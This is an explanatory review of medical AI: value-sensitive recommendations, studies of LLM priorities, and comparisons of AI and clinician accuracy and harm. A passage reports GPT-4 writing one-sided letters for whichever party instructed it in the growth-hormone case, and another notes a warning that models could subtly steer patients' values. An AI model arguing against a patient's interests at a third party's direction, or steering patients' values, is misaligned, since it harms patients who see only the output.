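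After choosing the participants, researchers have to combine answers that disagree, and how they do this can affect who gets treated. Suppose the panel from the earlier example has five members. Three favour weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which put patient A first. The other two favour 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, which put patient B first. If the members vote on the patients, A wins three to two. If they average their weights, B wins with a score of 0.65 to 0.62.

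This happens because A's lead under the first set of weights is small and B's lead under the second is large. With averaging, B would stay first unless more than 80% of the members held the first view. One argument for averaging is that it takes account of how strongly people feel. But one person's "twice as important" may be another's "four times", so people who use extreme numbers get more influence than those who answer cautiously. Voting avoids that, but it ignores a minority with much more at stake.

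*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) models people as having different preferences, whereas Freedman and colleagues had fitted a single set of scores to everyone. This keeps the disagreement visible for longer, but a kidney can still go to only one patient. Before adopting any weights, a committee can test them much as developers test candidate targets, by ranking the same patients with each group's weights and each way of combining them. Before choosing a formula, it should discuss the patients whose rank changes a lot.

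## Fitting recommendations to the individual patient's values

When two patients need the same kidney, somebody has to rank them by a shared set of weights, even if neither patient agrees with those weights. Most treatment decisions don't require choosing between patients. If Alice has chemotherapy, nobody else has to go without, so there is little reason to base the software's recommendation to her on other people's average preferences.

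### The case for value-flexible systems

*Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) makes this argument about Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for ranking cancer treatments. McDougall warns that if a system's value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine could slide back towards the paternalism of doctors who decided for their patients. McDougall instead proposes "value-flexible" AI, which responds to each patient's values and treatment goals. Because such software needs these values as input, it might also prompt doctors and patients to discuss them.

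The same argument applies to thresholds. Suppose breast-screening software estimates that a woman has a 5% chance of cancer. If she thinks missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as having an unnecessary biopsy, her threshold for a biopsy is 1/(1 + 49), or 2%, and she should have one. Another woman with the same estimate thinks missing a cancer is only nine times as bad, so her threshold is 10% and she should not. Software with a single built-in threshold would give both women the same recommendation, which would be wrong for one of them.

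Some philosophers therefore want the software either to show the probability or to adjust the threshold to each patient's answers to a questionnaire, like those financial advisers use to ask clients about their attitude to risk. The questionnaire would need a way for a patient to say that she feels differently this time, and the software would still need a default for people with no clear preference. Many patients also don't know that screening can find cancers that would never have harmed them, and they would have to learn this before their answers meant much.

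*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits a debate between McDougall and Ezio Di Nucci about whether such systems threaten patients' autonomy. One objection to McDougall's argument is that the software only gives evidence-based advice, and the doctor and patient can consider the patient's values when they decide. This objection holds if the advice is a forecast, such as the chance of surviving six months. But Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". As Muralidharan and colleagues point out, treatments trade length of life against comfort in different ways, so sorting them already involves a value judgement. A patient who cares most about comfort may never hear about a treatment listed as "not recommended".

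### Recommendations that patients can question

Muralidharan and colleagues think value-flexibility is important but not enough. They imagine a doctor who chooses a treatment without discussing it and tells his patient, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years". Even though he is right about what suits her and she has good reason to believe him, he has made a decision that belonged to her. Software with a perfect record of her values would have the same fault unless she could see how its recommendation followed from them.

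In their view, explaining how the software reached its answer would not help much. Suppose it recommends palliative care to a man called Hal partly because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. An accurate explanation would mention the badminton, which doesn't help Hal judge whether palliative care is right for him and might put him off a good recommendation. It would help him more to hear that chemotherapy can cause nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite, because he loves food and would not want to spend his last months like that.

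Justifiable AI is a proposed design that does not yet exist. One program would make the recommendation, and a second, based on a language model, would write one or more arguments to justify it. If the first program recommended against chemotherapy for Alice, the argument might be that the treatment would add only six months to her life and make her moderately unwell. Her doctor would check the medical facts. Alice might reply that six months is all she wants and that she can put up with feeling unwell, so they would reject the recommendation. Alice would only have to respond to the reasons given, so nobody would have to predict that a form would need a field for a granddaughter's birth.

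The second program's arguments need not match the way the first program reached its answer. Muralidharan and colleagues defend this by pointing out that some people's bad reasons for supporting the abolition of slavery don't weaken the good ones. This comparison works better for value judgements, which Alice can assess for herself, than for forecasts. If the first program relied on badminton because of a quirk in its data, its estimate of how long Hal will live may be wrong, and a fluent argument about mouth sores would hide the problem. Muralidharan and colleagues assume that the system is reliable on the facts, so a hospital would have to establish that separately.

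### One boy, three letters

Language models seem well suited to value-flexible care because a user can describe a patient's values in ordinary words. But they also respond to instructions from people whose interests differ from the patient's. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of the short 14-year-old boy in three separate sessions, with a different role in each. As his hormone specialist, it asked the insurer to approve growth hormone. As the insurer's representative, it refused. As his parents, it told him that his hormone levels were normal and that treatment could bring unnecessary risks.

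The letters used the same facts differently. The specialist's letter treated his bone age of 15 as a reason to hurry, while the insurer's treated it as a sign that he was growing normally. His hormone test result of 8 was below the usual American cut-off of 10 but above the 7 used in many other countries, so the model could use it to support either side.

Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) presents the case as a change in the model's judgement, which overstates it because two of the three prompts dictated the conclusion. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4 to request approval when writing as the specialist and to discourage the boy when writing as his parents. They left the answer open only for the insurer. The example shows that GPT-4 would argue for the side it was given, which is still a concern if an insurer writes the instructions and the family sees only the letter.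 It doesn't show what the model would have advised if asked to weigh the boy's own wishes.

### What a patient's statement changes

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested more directly whether models respond to what patients want. The study used two cases based on notes about patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. One was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

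Basu presented each case once with no stated preference and 12 more times, each with a different statement from the patient. The statements took opposite sides on six issues: quality versus length of life, risk, cost, natural remedies, the burden of treatment, and how far the patient wanted to make the decision. Four models answered each version once, for a total of 104 answers. Each model also rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5. For eight of the statements, Basu had predicted whether the rating should rise or fall.

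| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

A rating can change by at most four points, so the average changes were 13% to 27% of the maximum. (Basu also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which contradicts the study's other figures.) Whenever a patient had stated a preference, the models' output included a statement that it had been acknowledged, so a doctor can't use that statement to tell whether the recommendation changed.

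A small change is not always a failure. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so a patient who wanted gentler treatment could lower their ratings by only one point. In two of the three cases where Gemini's rating did not move as predicted, the patient had asked for fewer side effects or lower costs. If its cautious default already suited those patients, it was right not to change. A man with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests whatever he thinks about side effects. No clinician judged how far the recommendations should have moved, or whether the models' ratings matched the treatments they recommended.

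The models differed more in their defaults than in how they responded to patients' stated preferences. When the patient with chest discomfort stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendation 4, while Claude and Gemini rated theirs 2. If the models used the scale in the same way, switching models would have changed the advice more than a typical statement from the patient did. Labels could disclose these defaults, but *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* acknowledges that an individual patient may differ from any group's majority.

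Basu also tried six changes to the instructions, using GPT-5.2 and the chest-discomfort case. When the model had to list the patient's values before answering, its ratings moved slightly less than with the original instructions. When it had to score each treatment on several criteria, or state its own default leanings first, the number of changes in the predicted direction rose from four to five out of eight, which could easily be chance. Another version added a second step to check the advice against the patient's values, but Basu did not use the results to revise the advice, so this version could hardly have improved it.

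### Fifty forced choices

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents VALUEPRISM, a test of the priorities behind medical advice. It uses four principles common in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). The test consists of 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options that favour different principles. It uses cases because models, like doctors, do not always act on the values they state, so asking a model which principle matters most would be unreliable.

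In one case, a baby born 15 weeks early is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want intensive care to continue, but several clinicians worry that the procedures and sedation are disproportionate. They must choose whether to continue intensive care or take the baby off the ventilator and give comfort care.

Each option has a score for each principle: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's score from the first's gives a difference, D. The statistical model is

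*log-odds of choosing option 1 = w(A) × D(A) + w(B) × D(B) + w(N) × D(N) + w(J) × D(J)*

The letters stand for the four principles, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing option 1 divided by the chance of choosing option 2. The analysis estimates the weights, w, as in a discrete choice experiment. Suppose that continuing the baby's treatment promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, while stopping does the reverse. The differences are then +2 for autonomy and −2 for nonmaleficence. Someone with a weight of 0.4 on autonomy and 0.3 on nonmaleficence has log-odds of 0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.2, or a 55% chance of choosing to continue.

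Chandak and colleagues then convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%. The conversion magnifies small differences, so weights of 0.4 for autonomy and 0.3 for each of the others become shares of 33% and 22%. A 33% share does not mean that autonomy determined the decision in a third of the cases.

Twenty-five American physicians and 12 models completed the test, and each model answered every case ten times. The table shows the physicians, four of those models, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers tested later.

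| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians combined | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% | 69% | 13% | 6% |

The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. But in 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. So a patient who asks the same model twice probably won't hear a different opinion, as they might from a second doctor.

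Chandak and colleagues conclude that most of the 12 models fall within the range of their physician panel. Eight were no further from the physicians' combined priorities than most individual physicians were. The other four, which included GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy a share of only 6% to 13%. But all 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than the median physician did, and 17 of the 25 physicians gave it a larger share than any model did. Each case states what the patient or family wants, so a model that gives autonomy less weight will generally go against their wishes more often.

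The exact shares are uncertain. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, although physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed and edited nearly half of those they kept. When eight physicians scored the options again, the top priority changed for six of the 12 models. The physicians who took the test were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic hospitals, and no patients took it. Priorities also change between versions of a model. GPT-5.6 Sol gave autonomy about twice the share that GPT-5.2 did, and its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases.

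A further experiment tested value-flexibility more directly. The researchers reversed statements about what was at stake in cases given to three models, for example so that a patient who had wanted one treatment now wanted the other. This changed 23% of the answers. Rewording the statements without changing their meaning changed fewer than 9%, and repeating the question changed 3%. So the models responded to patients' wishes and not just to wording, though most recommendations stayed the same. Some recommendations should have stayed the same, because a patient's wishes are not the only consideration. The physicians never saw the reversed cases, so the 23% can't be compared with a human figure.

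### Kohane's Human Values Project

Kohane (2025), in *The Human Values Project*, calls for an international effort to collect decisions like these on a far larger scale. Isaac Kohane, of Harvard Medical School, also co-wrote the growth hormone article and the VALUEPRISM paper. A major part of the project, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record what laypeople and professionals decide in many clinical situations and what they think the right decision is. Kohane's main example is triage, deciding which patients to see first, because people already use AI models for it. Harvard Magazine reports that the project aims to test models in settings as different as rural India and Chinese and American cities, and to find out whether developers can adjust the models to local values.

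The early results are limited. According to Harvard Magazine, Kohane selected 200 pairs from 1,000 simulated patients and decided which patient in each pair should have priority. He put the same questions to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. All three mostly agreed with him on simple cases, but less so when both patients had urgent needs. Gemini came closest to his decisions, and GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself.

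Kohane then gave the models some sample decisions as a guide. GPT-4 moved closer to his choices and became more consistent, but Claude got worse on both counts. Fitting a model to a patient by showing it a few of her past choices therefore needs to be tested on the model being used. Because Kohane was the only judge, the test measures how well the models matched one doctor. Even a model that matched a whole city's choices could be wrong for an individual patient there.

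### Designs for the consulting room

The simplest design is to ask about the patient's preferences before recommending anything. Muralidharan and colleagues think a broad outline of those preferences is enough if the patient can question the result. They describe a model of ethical decisions by Meier and colleagues that lets users change the weight of each principle. But few patients could say what weight they give to beneficence, so questions about side effects or time at home would probably work better. Basu's results suggest that recording a preference doesn't guarantee it will affect the advice. Before using such a system, a clinic could enter the same cases with opposite preferences and have clinicians compare the two sets of recommendations.

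Another design shows how the ranking changes with the patient's goal. With the earlier lung cancer figures, the screen could show Alice that chemotherapy comes first if she wants the longest life or the best chance of being alive in six months, and that comfort care comes first if a month on chemotherapy is worth less than 0.40 of a healthy month to her. She doesn't need to work out her own weight, because she can instead decide whether she would prefer seven months on chemotherapy to four months of comfort care. She can change her answer later. The developer still has to choose which goals to show, and a long list could be as tiring as a long form.

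Doctors could also compare advice from several models with different priorities. Chandak and colleagues discuss this idea but warn that choosing the models is itself a value judgement. If all the models give autonomy less weight than most doctors do, their agreement might be misleading.

Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that describe the options and help patients think about which outcomes matter to them. They usually don't recommend a treatment, so they need no formula to rank the options. Their designers still choose the outcomes and the wording, and Yu and colleagues note that people's stated values can depend on how a question is framed. For example, a patient might react differently to a 90% chance of survival than to a 10% chance of death.

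A language model could make a decision aid more personal by answering patients' questions and adjusting its wording to them, but this also gives it more ways to influence them. Basu quotes a warning from Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that models could subtly steer patients towards certain values while the patients are still working out what they want. Other patients would rather not work this out, and one of Basu's 12 statements comes from a patient who trusts the doctor's judgement and wants to be told what to do. A decision aid that always presented every option would ignore that preference.

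### When the patient can't answer

A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia can't state a preference or question a recommendation. Relatives usually try to say what she would have wanted, but they may not know, and the responsibility can be hard to bear. A *patient preference predictor* is software that would estimate her wishes, which it could do from the choices of people like her. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that would draw on information about the patient herself, such as her earlier treatment decisions. Basu thinks the proposal raises the question of whether language models can represent a patient's values at all.

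One objection is that a prediction based on similar people treats the patient as a typical member of a group. If 80% of the group would refuse a ventilator, predicting refusal for everyone would be wrong for one person in five. Information about the patient's own life could help, but it might be old or have little to do with illness. It might also include messages she never expected her doctors to read.

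Testing a predictor is difficult too, because the patient can't confirm its answer. Researchers could test it on people who can still answer, but what healthy people say they would want in an imagined illness may differ from what they would want if they had it. In the kidney studies, some people changed their answers to the same question within two weeks.

Muralidharan and colleagues' story of the doctor who has known his patient for thirty years suggests the further objection that even a correct guess about her wishes is not her decision. This objection is weaker when she can't decide, since her daughter's guess is not her decision either. But the daughter can give reasons, and other people who knew the patient can challenge them. They can't do that if the software gives only a figure of 80%. If it also pointed to a treatment the patient had refused five years earlier, the family could discuss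 whether her reasons for refusing still applied.

Hospitals and insurers may save money when patients refuse expensive care, so they have a financial interest in what the software predicts. Someone independent should check whether it wrongly predicts refusal more often than it wrongly predicts acceptance.

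## Comparing AI and clinicians on the same cases

A hospital that counts an AI system's errors also needs to know how many errors clinicians would have made. The human error rate is hard to determine for diagnosis, the task researchers have studied most.

### How often clinicians get the diagnosis wrong

The best-known estimates come from reviewers who read medical records and look for diagnoses that someone missed, delayed or got wrong.

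| Setting | What the researchers counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| American outpatient care | Adults who experience a diagnostic error in a year | 5% |
| Emergency departments | Visits with a diagnostic error | 5.7% |
| Emergency departments | Visits where an error led to death or permanent disability | 0.3% |
| Hospitals | Admissions with a harmful diagnostic error | 0.7% |
| American hospitals | Patients with any diagnostic error, among those who died or moved to intensive care | 23% |

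The outpatient figure, which amounts to about 12 million people a year, is from *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014). The emergency figures are from *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US government. The hospital figures are from Gunderson and colleagues (2020) and Auerbach and colleagues (2024). The two hospital figures differ more than thirtyfold, mainly because Gunderson and colleagues looked at all kinds of patients and counted only harmful errors, while Auerbach and colleagues looked at the patients who had fared worst and counted every error.

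None of these numbers is very reliable. The emergency estimate is based on three studies from Canada, Spain and Switzerland with 1,758 patients in total, and American emergency doctors objected to applying it to their own departments.

All of them also count *adjudicated errors*, which are decisions that a reviewer judged wrong, whether or not the patient came to harm. Reviewers usually know how the illness turned out, so the right diagnosis can look more obvious than it was at the time. But they don't see a mistake if the patient recovers anyway or goes to a different hospital.

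### Microsoft's simulated patients

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving doctors and software the same cases, whose answers are already known. Microsoft published the most prominent recent comparison in *Science* in October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version worked.

One test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file provides only the information requested. If the published case doesn't mention a test that was ordered, the model generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Another language model scores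 the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the diagnosis would lead to much the same treatment as the true one.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has an existing language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one ranks the most likely diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.

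In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO got 83% of the complex cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The 2025 version reported 85.5% for the most accurate form of MAI-DxO and 20% for physicians, who were not allowed to look anything up. The ratio of the AI's score to the doctors' fell from more than four to 2.3, mostly because the doctors could now use references.

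The result also depends on which doctors are chosen. All 21 in the 2025 study were generalists working alone, and the best got 41% of the cases right. Patients with illnesses this puzzling would normally see specialists, often several. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison is with one physician or with a whole hospital team. One physician seems a fair comparison for a patient whose only doctor is a village GP, but a patient in a large teaching hospital has the whole team.

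The emergency result shows why these scores shouldn't be read as real error rates. Physicians got 53% of the simulated emergency cases wrong, about nine times the 5.7% in the government review, but they probably weren't nine times worse than usual. They could not see or examine anyone. Every wrong answer in a simulation also counts as an error, while reviewers of records generally count a missed diagnosis only if someone could reasonably have made it at the time. And many real emergency patients have an obvious problem, such as a broken wrist.

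The 2025 study also couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person, because all of the journal's patients were ill.

### Which model, and at what cost

Much of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the language model inside it. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the results for several models. On the complex cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on its own and about four points more with MAI-DxO. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 72% on its own and almost 87% with MAI-DxO. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO. OpenAI has since replaced both models with its GPT-6 series, so the study may understate what current models can do on cases like these.

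Microsoft also compared costs. The 2025 study estimated the price of diagnosing each patient, counting $300 for each visit plus the price of every test from an American health system's 2023 price list. On this measure, GPT-5 alone cost about $8,400 per complex case, and MAI-DxO cut that by about $3,000. Сизов describes Microsoft's figure as the cost of running the AI, but running it cost only about 15 cents per case in the 2025 study.

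In one case from the 2025 study, the cheaper diagnosis was also the correct one. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in all, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the right answer for $795.

But price is an imperfect proxy for the burden of testing, like the proxies in earlier sections. A painful biopsy could be cheaper than a painless scan. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would also have to account for risk, discomfort and waiting time.

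Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will get their usual care and also talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'.

### Breast screening in Sweden

A large randomised trial has tested AI in breast screening with real patients. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

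Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to screening with Transpara, software that scores each mammogram for cancer risk and marks suspicious areas. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The trial compared radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it, so its results can't show how well the software would do alone.

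| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The two groups were almost the same size, and the AI group did not have more false alarms than the other. In earlier results from the trial, radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

The share of cancers found at screening, which looks like the most impressive result, can rise just because screening finds more cancers. It would have risen to 78.4% (338 out of 431) even if 93 women in the AI group had developed cancer between screenings, as in the other group. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused trouble. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test, because they include many of the fast-growing ones.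 There were 12% fewer of them with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would make screening worse, and found that it did not. That result would be valuable to a country short of radiologists even if the software prevented no extra deaths. The trial used an older version of Transpara.

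### Choosing a treatment

In tests by two research teams, AI scored higher than doctors on treatment decisions as well as diagnosis. The physician Andrew Parsons nevertheless argued that doctors are still better than AI at weighing treatment options, in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, August 2026). For diagnosis, his article relies on a paper from each team, a 2024 trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues and a 2026 study of OpenAI's o1 by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science*. The table gives both teams' results and two others, as listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*.

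| Task | Model | Physicians | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in written cases | GPT-4 | 74% | 92% |
| Diagnosis in written cases | o1 | 74% | 97% |
| Treatment decisions in written cases | GPT-4 | 36% | 44% |
| Treatment decisions in written cases | o1 | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan after a first visit, with actors as patients | Gemini 1.5 Flash, specially trained | 72% | 95% |
| Requesting the relevant procedures, in simulated emergency care | GPT-4o and o1-preview | 38% | 54% |

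Parsons's claim fits GPT-4 better than its successor, o1. GPT-4 led doctors by 18 points on diagnosis but only 8 on treatment, while o1 led by 23 points on diagnosis and 55 on treatment. OpenAI and Google have since replaced all the models in the table.

The 34% is the share of points doctors earned on a rubric, so it does not mean that they mistreated two patients out of three. The long answer about a baby's fever showed how rubrics can reward thoroughness over judgement. Nobody can tell from the totals how much of the gap comes from this, and the GPT-4 trial had only five treatment cases.

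Parsons describes diagnosis as largely a matter of recognising a pattern and treatment as deciding what comes first, a distinction these scores don't address. A written case contains the facts its author thought relevant, so it can't test whether a doctor or a language model would discover that a man with asthma has lost his job and his insurance, which many of the doctors in Weiner's study missed.

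### Emergency patients and early guesses

Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1 the records of 76 real emergency patients. With only the information available at triage, o1 named the right diagnosis or something very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for a physician. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one patient with a history of lupus, which o1 correctly suspected was causing the symptoms.

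The difference is only nine patients (51 against 42), so another sample could easily give a larger or smaller gap. Like o1, the physicians worked from the text of the record and couldn't see how ill anyone looked. The result also concerns diagnosis, while the main decision at triage is how quickly someone needs care, which a nurse can often get right without knowing what is wrong.

A 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* found that language models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early, while several are still possible, according to M3 Global Research. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* reports that the study used 29 cases based on a standard medical reference and ran during 2025. It therefore did not test today's models.

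### Advice to the public

The results are much less favourable when ordinary people ask for help. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on a British-led study in which chatbots given a written description of a patient named a relevant condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action, such as going to urgent care, about 56% of the time. People who described the same situations to the chatbots in their own words identified the right condition in less than 35% of cases.

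The study randomly assigned 1,298 people to use one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to look for answers however they usually would. The chatbot users did no better than the other group. According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, the chatbot often mentioned the right diagnosis, but by the end of the conversation the person no longer considered it likely.

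All three models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions or make the urgent possibility harder to overlook. Developers have to test this with people, because the three models already scored 95% on written cases and a higher score there wouldn't show that a newer model does either of these things.

In June 2026, *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts* (Weaver, 2026) reported Penn State research in which chatbots answered everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reported the same month that a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". That figure appears to come from a study by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, which tested the free versions available in February 2025 with questions designed to push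 chatbots towards misleading answers. Its error rates are therefore probably higher than people would get with neutral questions (The New Daily, 2026).

OpenAI has made similar objections. In Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), a spokesperson said that one critical study used an older ChatGPT and that another did not reflect how people use it. The same report quotes Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, who encourages patients to use these tools because the advice is "substantially better than nothing". For someone who can't afford a doctor or get an appointment, the realistic alternative may be no advice at all. But in the British study, people without a chatbot could search for information themselves, and they did just as well as those with one.

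### Fewer errors, more harm

Accuracy doesn't measure how much harm errors do. At 76% accuracy, the other 24% of answers could be slightly out of date or could keep someone from calling an ambulance. Suppose doctors and an AI system each assess the same 1,000 people with headaches. The harm scores below are invented, with an unnecessary brain scan counting as 1.

| Error | Harm per error | Doctors' errors | AI's errors |
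|---|---|---|---|
| Orders an unnecessary scan | 1 | 90 | 50 |
| Fails to treat a migraine | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Misses bleeding in the brain | 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total errors** | | **100** | **60** |
| **Total harm** | | **2,170** | **6,090** |

The AI makes 40% fewer errors than the doctors but does 2.8 times as much harm. It does more harm than they do under any scoring that treats a missed bleed as more than 20 times as bad as an unnecessary scan.

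A small test would probably not detect the problem. In 100 randomly chosen patients, we would expect the AI to miss 0.6 bleeds on average, and there is a 55% chance that it would miss none. Its lower rate of unnecessary scans would show up much sooner. Evaluators who want to measure rare, serious errors need either very large samples or cases selected because a mistake would be dangerous.

Reviewers also have to look for errors of omission, where the system fails to recommend something the patient needs, as with missed bleeds and untreated migraines. A reviewer who checked only whether each recommendation was appropriate would count 90 errors for the doctors and 50 for the AI, and would find none of the missed bleeds.

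A hospital can't tell from the totals which patients are harmed, either. If 100 of the 1,000 patients need an interpreter, and five of the six bleeds the AI misses are in this group, then it misses a bleed in 5% of these patients and about 0.1% of the others. To find this out, the hospital would have to count serious errors separately for each group, which makes the samples even smaller.

### Measuring severe harm

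Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM test to find errors of this kind. It uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, so a model can lose marks for recommending something dangerous or for leaving out something important. In the first version, from 2025, about 77% of the errors were omissions. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that a model's safety was only moderately related to its scores on other medical tests.

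Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* that, in the latest version, the share of cases in which a model's advice could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. They consider this an alarming threat to public health. These rates are certainly too high for advice that nobody checks. But doctors had already taken these questions to specialists, so they were harder than most of what the public asks. The percentages also measure harm that could result if someone followed the advice, not harm that occurred.

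Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models were safer than generalist physicians on the same cases. Replacing a generalist's advice with advice from these models might therefore reduce harm, though replacing a specialist's might increase it. Llama 4 Maverick dates from April 2025 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026, and neither is among the strongest models now.

### Questions without a single right answer

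All of these comparisons require someone to decide which answers are correct. That is harder when the question is how much a new test result should change a doctor's mind than when it is whether a patient has a bleed in the brain, which a scan can confirm.

Script concordance tests are designed for such questions. Each item describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, adds a new fact, and asks how much more or less likely the diagnosis has become, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. An answer's score depends on how many experts chose it. If five of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and two choose 0, then answering +1 earns a full point, +2 earns 3/5 of a point and 0 earns 2/5.

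*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes SCT-Bench, a collection of 750 of these questions, and warns that a model with near-perfect marks on multiple-choice exams may do poorly on it. With an ordinary answer key, the five experts who didn't choose +1 would be marked wrong. Partial credit is fairer to them, but it still rewards agreement with the largest group. If the two who chose 0 had noticed something the others missed, a model that answered 0 for the same reason would lose more than half a point.

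## Comparing care with and without AI

Testing AI and clinicians separately can't show what happens when they work together, because a clinician may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Researchers have therefore begun to compare the care clinicians give with and without a language model. In studies from Kenya and Nigeria, whether the model seemed to help depended on who judged the care and what they could see.

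### Fewer errors in the records

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most of the patients. In January 2025 it gave about half its clinicians AI Consult, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell means a moderate concern and a red pop-up means a serious one. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but don't have to follow it.

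*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the program AI Consult. A random sample of 5,666 records went to 108 physicians, who did not know the study was about AI. They rated each visit from 1 to 5 on several aspects of care, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. By this measure, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

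The published figures imply that physician reviewers judged there to be treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% of visits with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those treated without the program and 3.8% of those treated with it said they felt no better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda got answers from only about 40% of patients. Even so, most of the errors probably made little difference to how patients felt a week later.

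The reviewing physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking and examination. If a clinician asks a man with a fever whether he has travelled recently but doesn't record the answer, a reviewer may count the missing answer as an error. A red alert that prompts the clinician to type the answer would remove the error without changing the man's care. Better notes can't explain all of the improvement, since the reviewers also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions.

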